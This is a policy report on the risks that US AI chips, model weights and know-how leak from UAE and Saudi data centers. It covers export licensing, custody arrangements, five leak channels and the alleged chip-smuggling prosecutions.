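# How AI technology could leak from data centers in the Gulf: five separate risks and what custody can do about each

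## What is being built in the Gulf and who controls it

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States and filling them with American chips. Washington blocked large chip exports to the Gulf until late 2025 because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Since then, the US government has approved the sale of well over 100,000 chips to Gulf companies and, for the UAE, waived the license requirement for a short list of buyers.

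Critics who warn that the technology will "leak" may mean that someone will carry chips off to China, steal a model, or rent computing time to a Chinese developer. They may also mean that engineers will spread what they know about training, or that the Gulf states will become AI powers themselves. A site's exposure to any of these risks depends a good deal on who owns the machines, who runs them, and who may inspect them. These can be different parties on a single campus.

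### The parts of an AI data center

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most of the chips going to the Gulf are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, whose current generation is Blackwell and whose next is Vera Rubin. Engineers mount several GPUs in a server and join thousands of servers through a very fast network into a cluster that can work on one job. The industry measures clusters by the electric power they need, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a recent Saudi order of about 6,000 Blackwell chips with 14 MW of power, or a little over 2 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, a 1 GW site would hold somewhat more than 400,000 chips.

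A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training finds these numbers. A cluster of chips runs examples through the model, measures how far each output falls from what the developer wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A large training run works best with its chips close together, while inference can be spread over many buildings and countries. Both require the weights to be on the machines, so OpenAI must put a copy of its model in Abu Dhabi before it can answer an Emirati ministry's questions from chips there. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why developers of closed models keep their weights secret.

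The land, buildings, chips and model weights at a site can each have a different owner. A Gulf company might own the land and the building, while a cloud company owns the chips, administers the servers and rents out time on them. The tenant might load weights that belong to a third company. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to control. Custody is more useful because it covers who physically holds, administers and can switch off the chips and models on a site, and who checks them. An American company runs the machines on a US-operated campus, even if the host country owns the land and buildings, while a Gulf company runs them on a host-operated campus.

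### The Emirati campus

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that people often confuse two Emirati projects. The UAE–US AI Campus is the master plan for a site of about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi, with room for up to 5 GW of data centers. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. At full load, the cluster would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use today.

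G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls the company, so it is hard to distinguish a private Emirati operator from the Emirati state. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If that arrangement holds, the first phase will be a US-operated campus on Emirati land. Much less information is available about the remaining 4 GW.

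Little of this appears to be running yet. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August the builder, Khazna Data Centers, had enclosed two buildings of 100 MW each and was installing equipment inside. Its commercial chief promised in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. In late October The National still described the first 200 MW as expected and everything after the first phase as only planned.

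The plan may change. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, six people familiar with the matter described a revised plan to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The first phase would go ahead at its present site, near an air base that hosts American troops, but with added protection. The later phases would probably be spread across several sites around the country, some of them underground, and officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. If the later phases are spread out, anyone checking on the chips will have to visit several sites instead of one, and the host government will have strong reasons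 to keep some of them closed.

Who gets the chips matters as much as who runs the buildings. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Those figures came from unnamed sources, not a published agreement, and the first licenses were far smaller. The figures do resemble a later US approval of 300,000 chips for neighboring Qatar, which the Commerce Department announced on 23 November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that up to 200,000 of those chips will go to data centers that American companies own and the rest to QAI, the Qatari state's AI company.

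### Humain and its tenants

Saudi Arabia has put its effort into one company, Humain, which launched in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Humain plans to have about 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

Unlike Stargate UAE, Humain already has customers on its own machines. In September 2026 it opened a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell systems for Saudi government bodies and companies, and it reported that a second cluster, with AMD chips, was live, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The American software company Adobe is moving some of its AI work to Humain, onto Qualcomm chips. Luma AI, a Californian startup whose models generate video, said it would begin using Saudi computing capacity within weeks, according to Semafor's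 *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Humain had earlier led a $900 million investment round in Luma. Both arrangements are host-operated, because Adobe and Luma are tenants on machines run by a Saudi company.

Other Saudi projects reverse the roles or add more parties. Amazon's cloud division is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a dedicated zone in Riyadh, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, an Arabic report on Humain's first Nvidia delivery. It also describes a network of data centers that Humain is developing with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, around a main site of more than 500 MW. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for a further 84 MW. Of that, 50 MW of Vera Rubin chips would serve one unnamed American client from June 2027, though the companies said this part still needed final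 agreements.

The most layered arrangement is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. Humain is developing a campus there with the infrastructure firm DataVolt, which will own and operate the site, and the cloud provider Nebius has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW from the end of 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius would rent this computing power to its own customers, who would be using machines in a building that DataVolt runs, on a campus that Humain markets. An American official who wanted to know what a given chip was doing might have to ask all three companies.

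### From a near-ban to the first licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of these chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China. A year later, having seen Chinese buyers go through third countries, it extended licensing requirements to more countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). From then on, exporters needed individual permission for each shipment of advanced chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

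In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this with a worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries would have had none. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), dozens of states in between, including the UAE, would each have faced a national cap on total computing power. A company from the middle group could exceed its country's cap only by earning a certification with security conditions attached. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced models.

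The system never went into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the older controls in place, including the license requirement for most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Formal repeal came eighteen months later, with a broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, Gulf access depended on bilateral deals and individual licenses.

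The main deal, the technology framework of May 2025, dates from the same week as the announcement, when President Trump was touring the Gulf. According to Reuters, the UAE was to get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology, and in return it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Saudi Arabia signed its own memorandum on AI six months later. *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, cites people who said that both deals contain terms against diversion but would not describe the security conditions.

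American companies received permission first. During 2025 BIS cleared Microsoft and Oracle, among others, to use advanced chips in their UAE projects, and Microsoft's president Brad Smith spoke of "very strict conditions". In November the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That is a lot of hardware by historical standards but little compared with what is planned. At the same power per chip as the Saudi order above, 35,000 chips would need around 80 MW, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. A few months later, Humain told Semafor that it expected to need 400,000 chips over four years.

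### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS changed the UAE's position more deeply than any single license could. The two main changes, set out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, have opposing effects.

The regulations sort countries into groups that determine which exports can go ahead without an individual license. BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and put it into A:5, a group of close American allies. This made many exemptions available. The most important, the Strategic Trade Authorization, lets approved recipients in the UAE buy certain military items, satellites and sensitive industrial goods without applying each time.

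Moving the UAE into country group A:5 would by itself have ended the license requirement for AI chips for the whole country, because BIS applies that requirement by country group and exempts members of A:5. BIS evidently did not want this, so in the same document it kept the requirement for the UAE by name and added an exception. No license is needed when the "ultimate consignee" (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) and all end users are on a list of approved entities.

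| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
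| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and government contractors | No | No | – |

The list allows the Emirati armed forces to receive top-end AI chips without a license, but not state-owned oil or telephone companies. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, is not on the list, although BIS says it intends to "favorably review" license applications that involve the fund. An American company's approval also covers its subsidiaries. The G42 and Core42 entries don't include subsidiaries, so as the list is worded, another G42 company would need its own approval. American developers outside the eight, such as Anthropic, are in the same position as any unlisted Emirati firm. Anyone may apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

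The July condition covers "all end users", so a single unlisted end user in the transaction brings the license requirement back. Without those words, an approved company could take delivery and pass the servers on to anybody. It is less certain that the condition covers a tenant who only logs in over a network. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Under that older interpretation, the July condition applies to end users of the shipped hardware but not to cloud customers.

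The approval of G42 and Core42, G42's cloud company, is temporary, and BIS describes its end in two ways that do not quite match. In the explanatory preamble it writes that the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or else apply to keep their status. The note in the regulation itself contains no such condition. It provides that their authorization expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so by the letter of the note even a G42 that had moved to Delaware would still need BIS to act. BIS does not define "U.S. company" in either place. It could mean an American headquarters, an American parent or a change in shareholding, as June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, pointed out to EnterpriseAM. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. That seems the likelier course to me only in the weak sense that nobody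 has announced a restructuring, and

April is still months away, and politics may also interfere. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Abu Dhabi firm's $500 million purchase of a stake in the Trump family's crypto venture influenced the chip approvals.

Being on the list does not override part 744 of the regulations, which requires a license for prohibited uses and users wherever they are. An exporter still needs a license if it knows that chips for G42 are really for a company headquartered in China, or knows of a prohibited weapons use. The rule of November 2026 added to part 744 a control on data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, and WilmerHale found no exception in it for data centers that American companies run. The rule kept the July arrangement for the UAE, including both the license requirement and the exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's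 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The July text does not cap the number of chips an approved entity may receive or set a security standard for the sites that will house them. The November 2025 licenses included both a cap and security requirements. G42 may well have equivalent duties under the bilateral framework or its contracts with American partners, but an outsider cannot confirm this from the regulation.

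### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Riyadh received the same allotment as Abu Dhabi on the same day but has since fallen behind. No Saudi body has a standing exemption like the Emirati one. Saudi Arabia is still among the countries for which advanced chips needed a license even before the November rule. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts their number at roughly 40. Humain buys under a license that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral". Amazon and xAI need no license for their chips in the UAE but have no matching exemption for their Saudi projects.

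Park attributes the gap mainly to defense ties and compliance. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it shares only with India, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with the local authorities. It is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Links to China explain less of the gap. G42 has divested from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and Humain has promised not to buy Huawei's equipment. But Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

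The Saudi position has one advantage for American control, because BIS can attach conditions to each license and tighten them in the next. BIS has less control over hardware already delivered. Revoking Humain's license would stop further shipments but leave the chips already in Saudi data centers with whoever runs them.

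## How to tell the five risks apart

The public argument over the deals seldom specifies what could happen to delivered chips in the Gulf, though that determines whether it matters that they stay there. Critics often list several dangers and ask for one remedy, while defenders often answer only the easiest danger to address.

### One answer for several worries

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* warns in a single sentence of stronger Gulf AI capabilities, diversion to China, theft of American intellectual property and misuse of advanced models. It then recommends that Washington impose clear conditions on the Emirati and Saudi companies that receive chips. Conditions could help with all four dangers, but each would need different ones. For example, a ban on reselling servers does nothing against a hacker who copies a model, and good cybersecurity won't stop Abu Dhabi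 from becoming an AI power.

The same thing happened when Congress first responded to the deals. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* described two fears in Washington in May 2025, that China would gain backdoor access to the chips and that critical AI infrastructure would end up outside the United States. That week the House committee on China introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require chipmakers to report diversion, and it would require location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a server at a known place. Both measures help against chips leaving the Gulf. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organization RAND, raised a different concern when he asked Axios how much control Americans have over servers "thousands of miles away in the desert". Confirming the servers' location doesn't establish who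 controls them.

The best-known example on the defenders' side is David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote in May 2025 that AI supercomputers weigh two tons and that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks". ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* objected that Chinese access over a network was far more likely than physical diversion, and that counting racks did not address network access. Sacks had limited that remark to diversion, but he was still talking about smuggling a month later, when he told an Amazon conference that racks "don't walk out doors" (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

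By January 2026, American politicians feared that US technology in general would fall into the wrong hands, but Sacks had not broadened his answer. *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser* (Combs, 2026) reports that he replied at Davos by pointing to detailed security agreements and saying of the machines that "this stuff is easy to inspect and validate". An inspector can confirm that a machine is present, but can't tell from the outside of a rack who is logged in or whether somebody copied a model last week.

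In March 2026 Sacks argued that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centers if they were serving China, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). But Iran's choice of targets mainly reflects what Iran believes about them. EnterpriseAM reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site supplied intelligence to the US military. The damaged facilities in the UAE were also Amazon's. These strikes are not evidence about whether a Chinese startup is renting a few racks from another provider. A similar inference seems to have influenced the July 2026 rule. An American official quoted in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* took the UAE's part in the war as proof that it was a reliable ally. The UAE may be a reliable ally and still have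 a dishonest reseller or a badly protected server.

Some analysts did keep the dangers apart. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (May 2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a separate measure for each problem they addressed. Recipients would need US permission before passing chips on and would have to report where the chips were. To limit remote use, Chinese customers would be barred from training advanced models on the machines. Sites that develop or deploy advanced models would follow the National Security Agency's cybersecurity guidance, and limits on chip numbers would keep frontier AI development in the United States. They mentioned the Gulf's shortage of talent but proposed nothing about the spread of know-how.

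### Four questions

This report calls each risk a channel, meaning a route by which a specific asset reaches someone the United States does not want to have it. The channels differ in what moves, who receives it, whether the act is illegal, and whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

| Channel | What moves | Who receives it | Illegal or allowed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Chips or servers, or the ownership of them | A buyer whom the export authorization does not cover, usually Chinese | Illegal without a license | Rarely, though the chips age |
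| Renting computing time | Use of the chips, which stay in place | A Chinese developer, directly or through an intermediary | Long allowed in most cases; under wider control since November 2026 | Further use, yes; a finished model, no |
| Theft of closed weights | A copy of the model's weights | A foreign state, a criminal group or a rival company | Illegal | No |
| Spread of know-how | Skill in building and running large clusters | Engineers, and whoever employs them next | Mostly allowed | No |
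| Growth of Gulf capability | Control over chips and models in the Gulf | The host state and its companies | Allowed, and an aim of the deals | Partly, by withholding new chips |

The risk in the last row differs from the others because it doesn't require anyone to break a promise. A Gulf government that uses its own licensed chips for its own purposes has received what Washington agreed to sell. Many of the objections to the deals still concern this risk. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, for instance, warned that Gulf governments could use the technology for surveillance, repression or military purposes, which catching smugglers would not prevent.

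Diversion is a broader category than smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user in a policy statement on training AI models. A G42 subsidiary that sold its servers to a barred company in Abu Dhabi could therefore commit diversion without moving them, and an auditor who counted the racks afterward would find none missing.

The law on rented computing depends heavily on what the supplier knows. Under the same policy statement, an exporter may need a license to ship chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), BIS also warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts their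 access to American goods, for supporting such training even if they had violated no rule. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese customer.

The plan to control exports of closed weights was dropped along with the diffusion rule, but stealing the weights is still a crime. A developer that loads its own model onto machines in Abu Dhabi has not leaked anything, but it has created another copy that someone could steal.

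The value of late detection depends on whether the damage can be undone. If an inspector discovers a Chinese tenant halfway through a training run, the operator can close the account and the tenant loses the rest of the run. Late detection also has some value for diverted chips, because Washington can punish the host by refusing the next shipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that AI chips need replacing every three to five years. An investigator who learns of stolen weights a month later can protect only the next model. The same is true of know-how, though there may be nothing to investigate.

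### The comparison test

A fifth question is whether the risk would be smaller if the same chips or model were in the United States or Malaysia. Any large cluster carries some risk wherever it is, so only the extra risk counts against the Gulf site.

Diversion is also a risk outside the Gulf. In March 2026 the US Justice Department indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to send AI servers to China. The accused was an American executive, so a ban on Gulf sales would not have affected that case. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy name India and Southeast Asia as the hot spots for chip smuggling, while their main request of the Gulf states is to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. The risk of diversion from a well-run Emirati campus might be higher than in Texas but quite a bit lower than in Malaysia.

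The law was also stricter in the Gulf than in Malaysia for a time. In July 2026, BIS was enforcing the chip license requirement only for certain country groups, and Malaysia was in none of them, according to the Federal Register. A Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could therefore buy chips without a license when an unlisted Emirati company needed one for the same chips.

With rented computing, the difference can be very small. Chinese developers can reach large clusters over the internet in many countries, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this made it impractical to deny the Gulf tens of thousands of chips. They also noted that American cloud companies have limited insight into what their customers do. A Gulf site adds risk only to the extent that it is harder there to check tenants or to make the provider answer questions from American investigators. If the same American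 company applies the same checks in Abu Dhabi and in Ohio, its tenants pose much the same risk in both places.

The risks involving closed weights and know-how depend partly on where the data center is. Hackers can attack a server in Virginia as well as one in Abu Dhabi, so the network risk need not change much with location. Physical access does change, as does the pressure a host government can put on the staff. Engineers also learn from working on an American cluster and may later leave for other countries, but a Gulf cluster gives the host's own companies a reason to hire and train people locally. The Gulf capability risk depends almost entirely on location, because chips in Ohio add nothing to what the Emirati state controls.

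The test's weak point is the choice of comparison. ChinaTalk assumes in its critique that the supply of advanced chips is fixed and that American companies could buy all of them, so every chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for the United States. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, argue that the deals strengthen America's supply of computing power. ChinaTalk concedes that the answer depends on what would otherwise have happened to the chips. If American companies could not have powered them at home, comparing Abu Dhabi with Ohio makes the Gulf look worse than it should, and another foreign site would be the fairer comparison.

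It also helps to compare sites that differ in only one way. A US-operated campus in the UAE differs from one in Ohio mainly in location. A host-operated campus differs in both location and custody, and the difference in custody may well be the larger one. Critics who compare a G42 site with an American one and blame the location are probably mistaking an effect of custody for an effect of location.

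### Hard cases

**A Chinese company's Gulf subsidiary rents a cluster.** This is renting, because the subsidiary gets only computing time and its parent company in China can receive whatever the subsidiary trains. If the subsidiary buys the servers instead, it is diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the company is located.

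Even the legality of the purchase is not clear-cut. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* presented the guidance as closing a gap that had let Chinese firms buy chips legally through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS maintains that the license requirement has applied continuously since November 2023, so those purchases needed licenses all along. Yet in the same document BIS told bona fide data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, so an operator could keep using chips whose purchase was, in principle, a violation.

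**A Gulf lab fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a purpose. This case belongs under Gulf capability, because the lab ends up with a better model of its own. The weights were already public, and they travel from China to the Gulf. Nobody has stolen anything, and no Chinese company is using the cluster.

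Two changes would alter that verdict. If the lab did the work for the Chinese developer, it would be selling computing time. If it published the improved weights, Chinese developers could download them like everyone else, but they could also download a model published by a lab in California, so by the comparison test the Gulf location adds little risk. The lab also meets only half of Sacks's own measure of success. He told Combs at Davos that America wins if the world uses American "chips and AI models", and this lab uses the chips but has chosen a Chinese model.

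**A rival copies a closed model's behavior through its public interface.** The rival sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This method, called distillation, is ordinary engineering when a developer applies it to its own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a big one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models in violation of the companies' terms of use.

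Distillation is not theft of weights, because the rival never touches them, though the developer may suffer some of the same commercial harm. The copy is also only partial, since the rival learns from a sample of answers. Hosting the model in the Gulf makes almost no difference to this risk. A customer who gets past the account checks receives much the same answers whether the model runs in Abu Dhabi or in Virginia. Two related acts would count against a Gulf site. The rival might rent a Gulf cluster to train its copy, which belongs under the renting channel. Or a host-operated data center might record other customers' questions and answers, if it could read them, and so get training material without querying the model. Custody matters in the second case, but it doesn't close the public interface, which is open to the world wherever the model runs.

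**G42 becomes an American company.** The July rule does not define what would make G42 American. The company could incorporate in an American state or be sold to American owners. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) also mentions a middle option, in which the most sensitive parts of the business would come under American control with a separate board. According to the Hindustan Times article, Emirati officials have privately indicated that American investors would own most of the company.

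These versions differ in who receives the chips. Incorporation alone would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control and the risks unchanged. An American owner that appointed the managers and held the passwords would take a good deal of capability out of Emirati control without moving the servers. It would do less to protect know-how, because the engineers would presumably be the same people.

**Iran strikes a data center.** Six months after the March 2026 strikes, Amazon said it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati data center zones, EnterpriseAM reported. A site in Ohio would almost certainly have escaped this serious loss. The risk of strikes matters when deciding whether to build in the Gulf, but a strike is not a leak, because it destroys computing power without giving it to anyone.

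A strike could still lead to a leak. If the operator's records were poor, a thief could pass off a stolen chip as one destroyed in the strike. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that when a data center is hit, a large cloud company moves its services to another one, typically abroad. An emergency move like that may put a closed model's weights on machines that nobody had prepared to protect them.

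## Diversion of chips to China

Many of the warnings about leaks concern someone shipping American chips to China. American prosecutors allege that this has already happened on a large scale outside the Gulf. Their cases also suggest at what stage of its life a chip is easiest to divert.

### Where chips go missing

A chip may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. Some buyers order directly from Nvidia or from a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell. Others buy through distributors, which supply a large and scattered network of small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Until delivery, a server is a crate identified by its label and papers. A reseller can name a false end user, and a freight company can send the crate on to another country. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after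 a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the goods.

Chips are also easy to divert from storage. The buyer has lawful possession, no customer is waiting for results, and a chip without power can't respond to an electronic check. Chips can stay in storage for a long time if they arrive before the building is ready. Khazna was still fitting out the first buildings of the Emirati campus in August 2026. If the chips that had reached the UAE by May were meant for that campus, they waited for months.

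Chips are much harder to divert once installed than while they are in a reseller's warehouse, where only one party is responsible for them and nobody is using them. One of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 GPUs and is connected to power, liquid cooling and a fast network. Removing it interrupts work that somebody is paying for, and the software that schedules jobs detects the loss within seconds. Several employees would have to help with the removal or ignore it. If the campus has a separate landlord, cloud operator and tenant, each has its own records and its own reason to ask where the rack went.

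Repairs are a small exception. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 older Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would send out roughly 160 a year, and a 1 GW campus about 1,800. Someone has to record where each one goes, because otherwise a missing chip could be explained away as failed and replaced.

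When a data center retires its chips, thousands of them leave the site at once, with permission and still working. This will probably happen around 2030 for the chips now arriving in the Gulf. Buyers still want old chips. The A100s in the Earthmade case, described below, were already a generation old when they allegedly went to China. The safest arrangement would be for the operator to return retired chips to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of a witness.

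The known security at G42's sites mostly protects installed machines. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes data centers that are physically locked down, with the computing equipment separated from systems such as cameras and cooling. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes a visit to one of them, where G42 and Microsoft representatives said the controls matched typical American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence against this. But commercial security is meant to stop outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee, while in the large smuggling cases the alleged culprits were the people who bought or sold the servers.

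### What prosecutors have alleged

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member. The charges remain allegations, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Business Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

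The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the company through Taiwan. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not say how much of that reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025.

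To prepare for inspections, the defendants also allegedly set up thousands of non-working copies of the servers in warehouses where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. The defendants later relabeled some of the copies for an inspection by the Commerce Department, and according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

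The second big American case of 2026 is smaller and simpler. On 1 October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The alleged exports went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, when American exporters needed no license to send such servers there. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

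The paperwork was weak evidence of where the chips ended up. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

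Other cases took similar routes. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California over shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment involving Thailand and Malaysia. None of these cases names a Gulf data center as a source of chips or a stop on the way. *Trump's Middle East trip has helped strengthen AI deals in the region*, a 2025 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, refers to "Middle East middlemen" who helped China get American chips, but gives no source or example.

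The Gulf's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the US government blocked large shipments to the region until late 2025 and there were few advanced chips there to divert. Investigators also tend to find these schemes late. The Earthmade arrest came about two years after the last alleged exports. At that pace, a Gulf diversion in 2026 might not reach court until 2028.

### How many chips, and at what price

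Estimates of the total are rough. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) cites a reported $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The alleged Super Micro shipments of $510 million at least partly overlap with that period. If both figures are right, one group may have moved about half of the total, but it is at least as likely that the total is too low. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

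The Earthmade order works out to about $280,000 per server, or $35,000 per GPU if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $1 billion would buy around 28,000 GPUs, somewhat fewer than the 35,000 much newer processors in G42's first license. Smuggling on that scale for a year would supply a large cluster.

The $35,000 is the price an exporter paid in California. The markup from that price to the one a buyer paid in China would better measure the motive to smuggle, but grey-market sellers have good reason to hide it, and the grey-market price probably moves with each change in the rules.

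### Can an auditor just count the racks?

David Sacks replies that two-ton racks are too big to smuggle and easy to count. In July 2025 he added that people wrongly imagine the chips "like diamonds in a briefcase", according to The National (2025). His argument holds only if the chips come in large units, large units are hard to move, a count shows that the real chips are present, and somebody does the counting.

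Sacks's description fits the new Gulf campuses much better than it fits the smuggling that has led to indictments. The GB300 systems going to the Gulf come as full racks, and G42's 35,000 chips would fill just under 500 of them. The alleged smugglers in the American cases dealt mostly in individual servers, which fit into boxes.

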